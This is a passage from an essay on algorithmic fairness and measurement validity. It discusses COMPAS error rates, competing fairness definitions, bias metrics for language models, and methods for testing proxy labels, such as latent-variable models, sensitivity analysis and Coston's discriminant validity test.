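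Chouldechova limits this analysis to penalties because some agencies use risk scores to decide whom to help. If a high score led to an offer of voluntary drug treatment, false positive rates would be just as unequal but would do much less harm. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) also argues that the mathematical result does not settle the question. It argues that the field must reform its methods and move from formal to substantive fairness, instead of relying on mathematical tests to decide whether an algorithm is fit for use.

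### One value, two formulas

Jacobs and Wallach treat individual and group fairness as conflicting understandings of fairness. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar outcomes, while group fairness requires parity between groups. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns denies that the two conflict in principle.

Binns describes an employer whose model favours men when choosing candidates for interview. After the employer adjusts the model, a man who misses out complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. He seems to be appealing to individual fairness against group fairness. But suppose one of these women has a year's less experience than he does because her last manager gave the best projects to men. Someone who thinks bad luck shouldn't count against people would regard the two candidates as similar and want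 a procedure that treats them alike. The same value then supports both correcting for the group and treating similar individuals consistently. The remaining dispute is partly about facts, such as whether the manager's favouritism explains the missing year.

Binns also considers the idea that everyone deserves to be judged as a unique person. A model that satisfies individual fairness doesn't do this, because it gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features, in effect treating them as a small group.

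This is a difficulty for Jacobs and Wallach because it shows that two people with the same values can defend incompatible formulas if they make different assumptions about the facts. But the two may share those values only in general terms. People who both want to remove the effects of luck can still disagree about whether a talent for mathematics is luck, and Jacobs and Wallach say that similarity is itself essentially contested. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) therefore goes too far when it concludes from Binns's argument that the philosophical ideas behind individual and group fairness are the same.

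### What unequal errors are evidence of

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that ProPublica and Northpointe did not have rival conceptions of fairness. Northpointe's measure, whether flags are equally reliable across groups, concerns what a judge should believe about a flagged defendant. Hellman thinks it is ill-suited to fairness, which usually concerns how people act. Error rates do bear on action, but she regards a difference in them as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. The cause might be biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice.

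Hellman's preferred warning sign is a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and missed 532, or about three wrong flags for every two misses. For white defendants the numbers were 349 and 461, or about three wrong flags for every four misses. In the invented example the ratio is one to one in both groups (200 to 200 and 120 to 120), even though the false positive rates are 40% and 17%. Counted this way, the ratio depends only on PPV and FNR, so different base rates alone can't make it unequal. It would raise the alarm about COMPAS but not about the invented tool. (Hellman also describes the measure as a ratio of rates, and by that version the invented groups would differ.)

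If Hellman is right, Jacobs and Wallach are wrong to say that both metrics operationalize understandings of fairness. But she separates belief from action too sharply. Suppose 80% of flagged white defendants and 40% of flagged Black defendants went on to commit crimes. A judge who detained every flagged defendant would jail Black defendants on much weaker evidence, which is unfair treatment caused by a difference in what the flag means.

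Hellman's main remedy is to make the tool more accurate, if necessary by letting it take race into account. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people, and a tool that took race into account could use housing only where it improved the prediction. This makes sense only if the label is sound, which is doubtful when the label is arrest.

### Who hears that there was a choice

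Jacobs and Wallach worry that people will stop examining a system once someone has labelled it "fair". *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which uses COMPAS as a teaching example, imagines a company telling a judge that it has mathematically proven its algorithm fair. The proof might be correct for one of the three main definitions, but it couldn't cover all of them. A judge who didn't know about the other two would have no reason to ask why the company picked that one.

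Explaining the options may not be enough. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, by Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, cites research in which members of the public interpreted the same metric differently depending on the explanation they received. A county that consulted residents about false positive rates could get different answers if it described false positives as "innocent people jailed" rather than "errors on the side of caution".

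### Bias in language models

A language model produces text, so researchers often have no yes-or-no decisions to compare between groups and must choose something else to count. Truong and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that identified 15 different metrics for the text that models generate, and they sort such metrics into three kinds. Some compare how often neutral words such as "engineer" appear with "he" or "she". Others change "he" to "she" in a prompt and use a second model to compare the replies. The rest count words from a list of insults or stereotypes.

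Even the simplest of these measures needs a standard to compare against. Suppose 15% of a country's engineers are women, and a model makes 15% of the engineers in its stories women. The model is accurate if its stories should match the workforce, but off by 35 percentage points if men and women should appear equally often. Collecting more generated text would not show which standard is right. A novelist who wants a realistic office might prefer the first, while a teacher writing a careers leaflet might prefer the second.

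Some measures are poor by any standard. Many benchmarks for stereotypes contain pairs of sentences that should differ only in the group they mention, so that researchers can see which one a model favours. According to Truong and colleagues, Blodgett and colleagues found serious faults in widely used benchmarks in 2021. Some pairs had typing errors or missing words, or differed in several ways at once. Others compared groups or attributes that aren't comparable. In an invented example, one sentence says that Somalis are violent and the other says that cyclists are violent. If a model gives the second a lower probability, that might be because people seldom describe cyclists that way, or because one word is more common than the other, so the result is weak evidence of prejudice against Somalis.

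Truong and colleagues also cite work in which different metrics for the same bias gave contradictory results. This may be a failure of convergent validity. But if the designers never defined bias, the metrics might have measured different things, and nobody could tell which explanation was right.

Wallach, who wrote *Measurement and Fairness* with Jacobs, returned to this problem with other colleagues in 2025. Their framework, which draws on political science, divides measurement into four steps. Researchers start with a broad and vague concept, define it explicitly, turn the definition into a scoring procedure, and apply the procedure to data. Truong and colleagues think earlier frameworks gave designers of bias measures too little guidance on writing the explicit definition.

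They propose a definition with three parts. The designer names a harm or benefit, the "morally arbitrary" factors that shouldn't affect who gets it, and the "morally decisive" factors that can justify a difference. In symbols, a system is fair if

*F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)*

where *F* is the distribution of the harm or benefit *b*, *d* is any level of the decisive factors, and *s* and *s′* are any two sets of arbitrary factors. Among people who are alike in the ways that matter, the system must spread benefits and harms in the same way whatever their race or sex.

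Applying the definition to COMPAS reveals some hidden choices. If the harm is being flagged as high risk and the arbitrary factor is race, the formula requires equal error rates when a new arrest is the only decisive factor, and equal selection rates when nothing is decisive. Anyone who prefers one metric to the other therefore has to say whether a new arrest can justify a difference in treatment, a question that a defendant can understand and answer.

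Truong and colleagues say their framework doesn't settle which factors are arbitrary and which are decisive, and their own examples show how hard that is to decide. They list writing style and slang as arbitrary, and literacy as decisive. Suppose a man with poor spelling asks a chatbot whether he can take a painkiller with his blood-pressure tablets, and it leaves out a warning that it gives to better spellers. Under their formula, the omission is unfair if his spelling counts as writing style, but allowed if it counts as literacy. Most people would want the chatbot to use simpler words for him and keep the warning. To write that into the definition, the designer has to treat simpler wording and missing safety advice as separate harms, and let literacy justify only the first.

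## Testing a proxy when the construct cannot be observed

A school district can't directly check a score meant to find pupils who needed help, because it can't count those pupils the way a reader can count how often a chatbot's replies leave out a safety warning. In some fields, analysts can observe the missing outcome later or measure it for a few people. *proxymate* (2026) describes a way to check and correct proxies in such cases. For example, a company might use customers' activity in their first week as a proxy for whether they will still subscribe in a year, then check a year later who still does.

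Researchers have developed indirect tests of proxies for constructs such as need. Each test depends on an assumption about how the construct relates to recorded data, and its result is only as believable as that assumption.

### Several measures of one illness

Obermeyer and colleagues replaced a misleading label with a better one. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* that a score can be fair by one measure of health and unfair by another. Instead of choosing one measure, they treat health as a latent variable underlying several, and they try this on the artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released.

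They began with a score that predicted cost and made a standard correction for race. They included race when they fitted the model, then computed every prediction as if the patient were Black, so two patients who differed only in race got the same score. The correction helped only a little, and among patients with the same score, Black patients still had more chronic conditions.

Next they used eight proxies instead of cost alone: total cost, avoidable cost, the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure and four blood tests. In their model, a patient's health *h* depends on the previous year's records, and each proxy depends on *h*, as in the reflective model of mathematical skill.

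A score that predicted *h*, with the same correction for race, removed most of the difference. Finally, they let cost depend on race as well as on health. At equal health, white patients' costs came out 21.9% higher than Black patients' costs. (A table caption in the paper implies the opposite direction, but the text agrees with what Obermeyer and colleagues had found.)

The model assumes that once we know *h*, one proxy, *y₁*, gives no further information about another, *y₂*:

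*p(y₁, y₂ | h) = p(y₁ | h) × p(y₂ | h)*

That is hard to believe here. Avoidable cost is part of total cost. If two patients are equally ill, the one who sees doctors more often will probably have bigger bills and more diagnoses. So *h* may partly measure contact with doctors, which is one reason cost was misleading. The check on the new score is also less independent than it looks, because the number of chronic conditions is one of the proxies behind *h*.

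Testing a proxy also requires an assumption about which proxies to trust. A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whatever their group. Psychometricians usually look for violations using "anchor" items that they assume are unbiased, and these items fix the scale of the latent variable, as *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) explains. Suppose group B scores five points lower than group A on one maths test and the same on two others. These scores are consistent with two explanations. The first test is biased against group B if the other two are the anchors, but if the first test is the anchor, group B is weaker at maths and the other two overstate its ability. And if all three tests understated group B's ability by five points, the model would show a difference in ability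 and no bias.

*Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026) presents a protocol for comparing the sentiment of comments on different online platforms. Researchers fit three versions of the model, each with a different assumption about the anchor. They may claim bias, or its absence, only if all three versions agree. Otherwise they report the result as inconclusive. Agreement rules out a false result caused by the choice of anchor, but not one with another cause.

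### Mapping the errors, then limiting them

An analyst with only one proxy can't fit a latent-variable model, but can still work out how the proxy might misrepresent the construct. For this, Guerdan and colleagues recommend drawing a causal diagram in *Ground(less) Truth*. For a tutoring programme, the diagram would include the pupil's recorded features, facts that only a teacher knows, the decision to offer tutoring, the pupil's need and the graduation record, with an arrow from each variable to any others it influences.

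The diagram helps the analyst look for five problems:

- The label may mismeasure the construct.
- The decision may change the outcome, as when tutoring helps a pupil graduate.
- The outcome under a different decision may be missing, as with defendants whom a judge detained.
- Past decisions may have favoured some kinds of people, who are then over-represented in the data.
- Something outside the data may have influenced both the decision and the outcome.

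If the decision can't affect the outcome, as when someone judges how nutritious a meal is, only the first problem matters.

Guerdan and colleagues also separate two models that developers usually treat as one. A measurement model estimates the construct from the records, and a prediction model predicts that estimate from the features. Held-out data can test only the prediction model. Anyone who uses a label as it stands is also using a measurement model, in which the label equals the construct (*Y∗ = Y*). Guerdan and colleagues found this assumption in 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with algorithmic help.

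The "Oracle Test" is a thought experiment that Chouldechova and others devised while studying child welfare tools. The developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. Even if Nevada could predict graduation perfectly, a principal could still complain that a homeless pupil had lost support. The exercise takes almost no effort, but it can't show how big a problem is.

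Sensitivity analysis can put bounds on the error that a proxy introduces into a fairness metric. Fogliato and colleagues calculated algebraically how many undetected offenders it would take to overturn findings about COMPAS. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates the method for most combinations of parity metric and error. The analyst draws a diagram of how the label could differ from the construct, then sets a limit on how often it does. Software searches the causal models that fit both the data and the limit for the lowest and highest values the metric could take.

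Suppose a firm uses performance reviews as a proxy for employee quality, and tests a hiring model on 1,000 women who already work there. The reviews rate 100 of them as good, and the model would have rejected 20 of these, an error rate of 20% among good employees. If up to 2% of the reviews are wrong, as many as 20 women have the wrong rating. The true error rate could be zero, if the 20 women rated good whom the model rejected are actually bad at the job. It could also be 33%, if 20 of the women with poor reviews whom the model rejected are actually good at the job, since the model would then have wrongly rejected 40 of 120 good employees.

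These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they distort the result most, but Fawkes and colleagues found that small errors could make real fairness assessments unreliable too. They examined 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research and judged 69% to have a proxy problem. All 14 had at least a proxy problem, missing people, or a policy that affected the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group's loans harder to repay, which worsens the group's repayment records. They also trained a model on Adult, a well-known dataset, to have equal error rates across groups. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the true gap in error rates could have been as large as is mathematically possible.

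Predictive parity was the most fragile metric and equal selection rates, which don't depend on labels, the most robust.

Extra assumptions narrow the range, sometimes too much. When Fawkes and colleagues repeated the COMPAS analysis assuming that the police's chance of catching a reoffender didn't depend on the person's features, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single number. Under that assumption, the reoffenders whom the police caught would be a random sample of all reoffenders in their group, so the tool would have missed the same share of caught reoffenders as of all reoffenders. But the police are more likely to catch people in neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, so the single number would depend on a false assumption. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can make the method "dangerously misleading", and advise analysts to start with as few as possible.

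### Does the score predict success or race?

Coston approaches the problem from the other side, by asking whether a score predicts something it shouldn't. The main example is a model that predicts whether law students will have above-median grades in their first year, based on their undergraduate grades and their results on the LSAT, the law school admission test. A law school wants to find people who will succeed, which is a construct. The test has five steps:

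1. Choose some outcomes that could reasonably stand for success (first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam) and one that the score has no business predicting, such as race.
2. Use some of the data to convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome.
3. On the remaining data, calculate the loss for each applicant and each outcome.
4. Rank the four losses for each applicant, so that 1 is the best-predicted outcome and 4 the worst.
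5. Compare the average rank of the forbidden outcome with the ranks that result from shuffling the four losses at random.

Coston established the score's discriminant validity with respect to gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of applicants and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. Coston did not establish it with respect to race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%.

By design, a score that predicts race just as well as it predicts success should pass the test no more than 5% of the time. There is no similar guarantee that a good score will pass, and it may fail because the sample is too small. A failure is therefore inconclusive, and Coston suggests getting more data first.

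More data might not help with the law-school result, however, because base rates could also explain it. They are also a reason for caution about age in the COMPAS data. White people make up 93% of the law-school applicants, so a score with no information would convert to a 93% probability that each applicant is white and a 50% probability that each has above-median grades. Race would then seem better predicted than first-year grades for the 93% of applicants who are white.

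Two of Coston's other results fit this explanation. One model, built with a method designed to remove information about race, failed the test even though its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with any of the three measures of success. The original model also failed when Coston made high family income the forbidden outcome. It was barely better than guessing at ranking applicants by income, but only 8% had a high income, and for the other 92% it predicted income better than grades.

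There is still a reason to worry about the original score, because it predicted race better than it predicted the first-year grades it was trained on. Its area under the curve, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for grades. Some records are missing from the dataset, particularly for non-white applicants, which may have affected these figures. A better test might measure how much the score improves on guessing the average for each outcome.

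In the COMPAS data, the result for race narrowly missed the threshold for passing. The threshold was 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05 because Coston was also testing age, so a company that tested only race could have reported a pass.

### People as measuring instruments

When labels come from people's judgements, such as whether a post is hateful, researchers can study the judges. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* treats the tendency to give a label as a sum:

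*Y = μ + β + ρ + σ*

Here *μ* is the right answer for the item, *β* is how hard or ambiguous the item is for everyone, *ρ* is the labeller's lasting habits, and *σ* is temporary influences such as tiredness. Estimating these terms requires several people to label the same items, preferably more than once.

The paper tries this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first and explained why. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers, including their own. When the paper took the consensus as the truth, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ambiguity measure came from the pattern of labels. When the paper instead took each person's later judgment of their own answer as the truth, errors varied little from item to item, but some people rejected their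 own answers far more often than others.

The paper concludes that the labellers were mostly applying different but consistent readings, not missing a single truth. The evidence is mixed. In the reviews, the variance between items was 0.94, compared with 0.02 between writers and 0.23 for particular pairings of writer and reviewer. By the paper's own rule, a large variance between items is evidence of a shared truth. Only the reviewers' strictness varied more (1.16), and that estimate rests on four reviewers.

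Labels alone also can't separate the right answer from a mistake that every labeller makes, no matter how many are collected, because *μ* and *β* in the equation both belong to the item. If all the labellers misread a dialect as rude, their labels look the same as they would if its speakers were being rude.

### Protocols

Some researchers prefer a written procedure to a single test. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, use validity theory to write questions for people deciding whether to build a predictive tool. The questions start with whether the predictive task is legitimate, so those people may decide not to build the tool.

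*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier account of Wallach's four-step framework for generative AI. Wallach and colleagues complain that researchers tend to skip the explicit definition. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) want researchers to define, operationalize and apply the context and the metric as well as the concept. Someone who asks whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who spell badly would have to say what counts as worse advice, which users and questions matter, and whether to use an average or give more weight to rare dangerous answers.

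The most detailed procedure is the Construct Validity Protocol, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, propose for measures based on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent texts. Researchers often treat the distance between two embeddings as a measure of something social, such as how novel a scientific paper is. Suppose an embedding has one part, *c*, that reflects the paper's ideas, and another, *z*, that reflects its topic and style. The squared distance between papers *i* and *j* is then

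*‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²*

A total of 25 could be 24 for ideas and 1 for topic, or the reverse. In practice the two parts are also mixed together.

The protocol has three phases. Researchers first define the construct, list what might be confused with it, and collect texts that clearly have a lot of it, clearly have little, or are borderline. Experts check whether the measure ranks these texts sensibly. The researchers then design the measure to reduce the confusion, for instance by replacing names with placeholders or by subtracting the score of a version rewritten to remove the construct. Finally, they report up to five kinds of evidence on "validity cards": stability under small changes, agreement with an independent measure, separation from the confusing factors, differences between known groups, and prediction of later outcomes.

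Li and colleagues completed two of the five cards for a score that detects gratitude in short comments. Eight versions of the score agreed well (0.85, where 1 is perfect), but features meant to capture topic explained 78% of the variation in the score, which is a warning sign under the protocol. This may be a false alarm, because the features came from word counts and people usually express gratitude with words like "thanks". A researcher listing confounders can include part of the construct by mistake. There was a clearer fault in the example comments, where a sarcastic "thank you" to someone ungrateful counted as gratitude.

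Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text. Eleven gave solid evidence of reliability, one showed agreement with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out confounding factors. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, since Li and colleagues recommend that future reviews use two independent coders.

### Costs and blind spots

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
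|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable model | Several proxies for the same people | A proxy that treats one group unlike the others do | A bias that all the proxies share |
| Causal diagram | People who know how the records came about | A kind of error nobody had considered | The size of the error |
| Sensitivity analysis | Labels, predictions, groups and a limit on errors | A fairness result that a few wrong labels could overturn | Whether those labels are wrong |
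| Coston's test | Scores, acceptable outcomes and a forbidden one | Evidence that a score predicts the acceptable outcomes better | A fault in the acceptable outcomes |
| Labelling model | Repeated judgements by several people | Ambiguous items and erratic labellers | A prejudice that all the labellers share |
| Full protocol | Experts, independent measures and later outcomes | Several of these faults | A badly drawn definition |

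A district that has just bought a dropout model could draw the diagram and run a sensitivity analysis with data it already has. This would probably show that the model's fairness figures are unreliable, but not which pupils the model gets wrong. To learn that, the district would have to pay for new evidence, for instance by asking counsellors to interview 200 pupils without seeing the model's scores. The interviews would also be a proxy, but their errors would probably differ from those in the graduation records, so for this purpose they would be more useful than another 20,000 rows of the old data.

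### Assumptions that can't be tested

A sceptic could object that each of these methods relies on an untested link between proxy and construct, and so may have little advantage over trusting the proxy directly. Boeschoten and colleagues can't test whether their proxies are independent given true health, because nobody has recorded true health. Coston needs someone to decide that grades are an acceptable sign of success. A limit of 5% on wrong labels is a guess.

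Every test of a proxy label requires an assumption about how the label relates to the construct. Using the label as it stands also requires one, that the label and the construct are the same, and this is usually the least believable assumption of all. When analysts write down a weaker assumption, other people can challenge it. For example, a criminologist who reads that the police are assumed to catch all reoffenders with equal probability can point to the different arrest rates in Memphis and Nashville.

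Analysts can also vary their assumptions and see what changes. In *Construct Validity*, a set of lecture slides, Dell and Rambachan (2026) do this for the nomological network that Cronbach and Meehl described. Researchers list the candidate measures, then write each prediction about the construct as an inequality. A measure *m* might have to correlate with a related quantity *Z* and hardly at all with an unrelated quantity *W*:

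*Corr(m, Z) ≥ c* and *|Corr(m, W)| ≤ d*

They keep every measure that meets all the conditions and report the full range of answers those measures give.

Suppose a district has five candidate measures of need. To qualify, a measure must have a correlation of at least 0.3 with pupils' own reports of needing help and a clearly higher average among children in foster care. Three measures qualify, and group B's share of the neediest pupils is 22%, 30% or 35% depending on which is used, so the district should report a range of 22% to 35%. If raising the required correlation to 0.4 would eliminate the measure that gives 35%, everyone can see that the top of the range depends on that threshold and can argue about it.

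This makes disagreement more orderly, but people can still choose the list of measures or the thresholds to suit themselves. Dell and Rambachan worry that AI has made new measures so easy to create that researchers may search through them for a convenient one. They also accept that "validation cannot recurse forever", since the quantities used to check a measure need checking too. They advise relying on a few well-established quantities instead of many doubtful ones.

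### Back to the choice of target

When a model fails a parity check, developers often retrain it with a fairness constraint. Coston argues that when the failure is one of validity, developers should instead go back and ask whether they chose the right target, whether the data can support it, and whether the task suits prediction at all.

One of Coston's examples is a British system for detecting benefit fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as the label. This put a man who lied about his savings in the same class as a woman who misread a form. Independent investigations found that the system made more errors for some groups, including groups defined by age and disability. A fairness constraint could have made the system flag disabled and non-disabled people at equal rates, but the system would still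 have treated honest mistakes as signs of fraud. The department needed a label that separated fraud from honest mistakes, such as the findings of completed investigations, though these would have had biases of their own.

A correction can also make matters worse if the labels used to check it are wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this with software that outlines objects in pictures. The researchers deliberately damaged some labels to compare the apparent gap in performance between groups with the real one. In one experiment on photographs of faces, increasing the damage from 50% to 75% shrank the apparent gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the real gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer who saw only the apparent gap would have thought the software was getting fairer.

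Fairness constraints can still help when the labels are wrong in the way Blum and Stangl's proof assumes. Coston allows developers to try fairness methods once they have re-examined the target, but warns against repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes, since a bad model will pass by luck after enough attempts.

### When to stop predicting

Sometimes a new label won't help either, because the remaining candidates may all be poor or the Oracle Test may show that even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle the decision. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a general case against systems, such as COMPAS, that predict what will happen to individuals and are used to make decisions about them. They argue that the usual faults of these systems, including poor proxies for what the decision-maker cares about, are hard to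 remove by redesign, and that developers should have to justify using such a system before anyone has to prove it harmful.

That is a reasonable burden to put on a company selling a score to courts, since defendants are badly placed to gather the evidence. But someone still has to decide whom to release, and a judge without a score may make worse decisions from the same arrest record. The case for abandoning a prediction therefore depends on what would replace it. The case is weaker when an institution has to ration something scarce and its staff have no better information, as with a hospital programme that has 100 places for 5,000 sick patients. Institutions have more reason to abandon a prediction when they can help people without ranking them. For example, a court that wants fewer missed hearings can text every defendant the day before without predicting who would forget.
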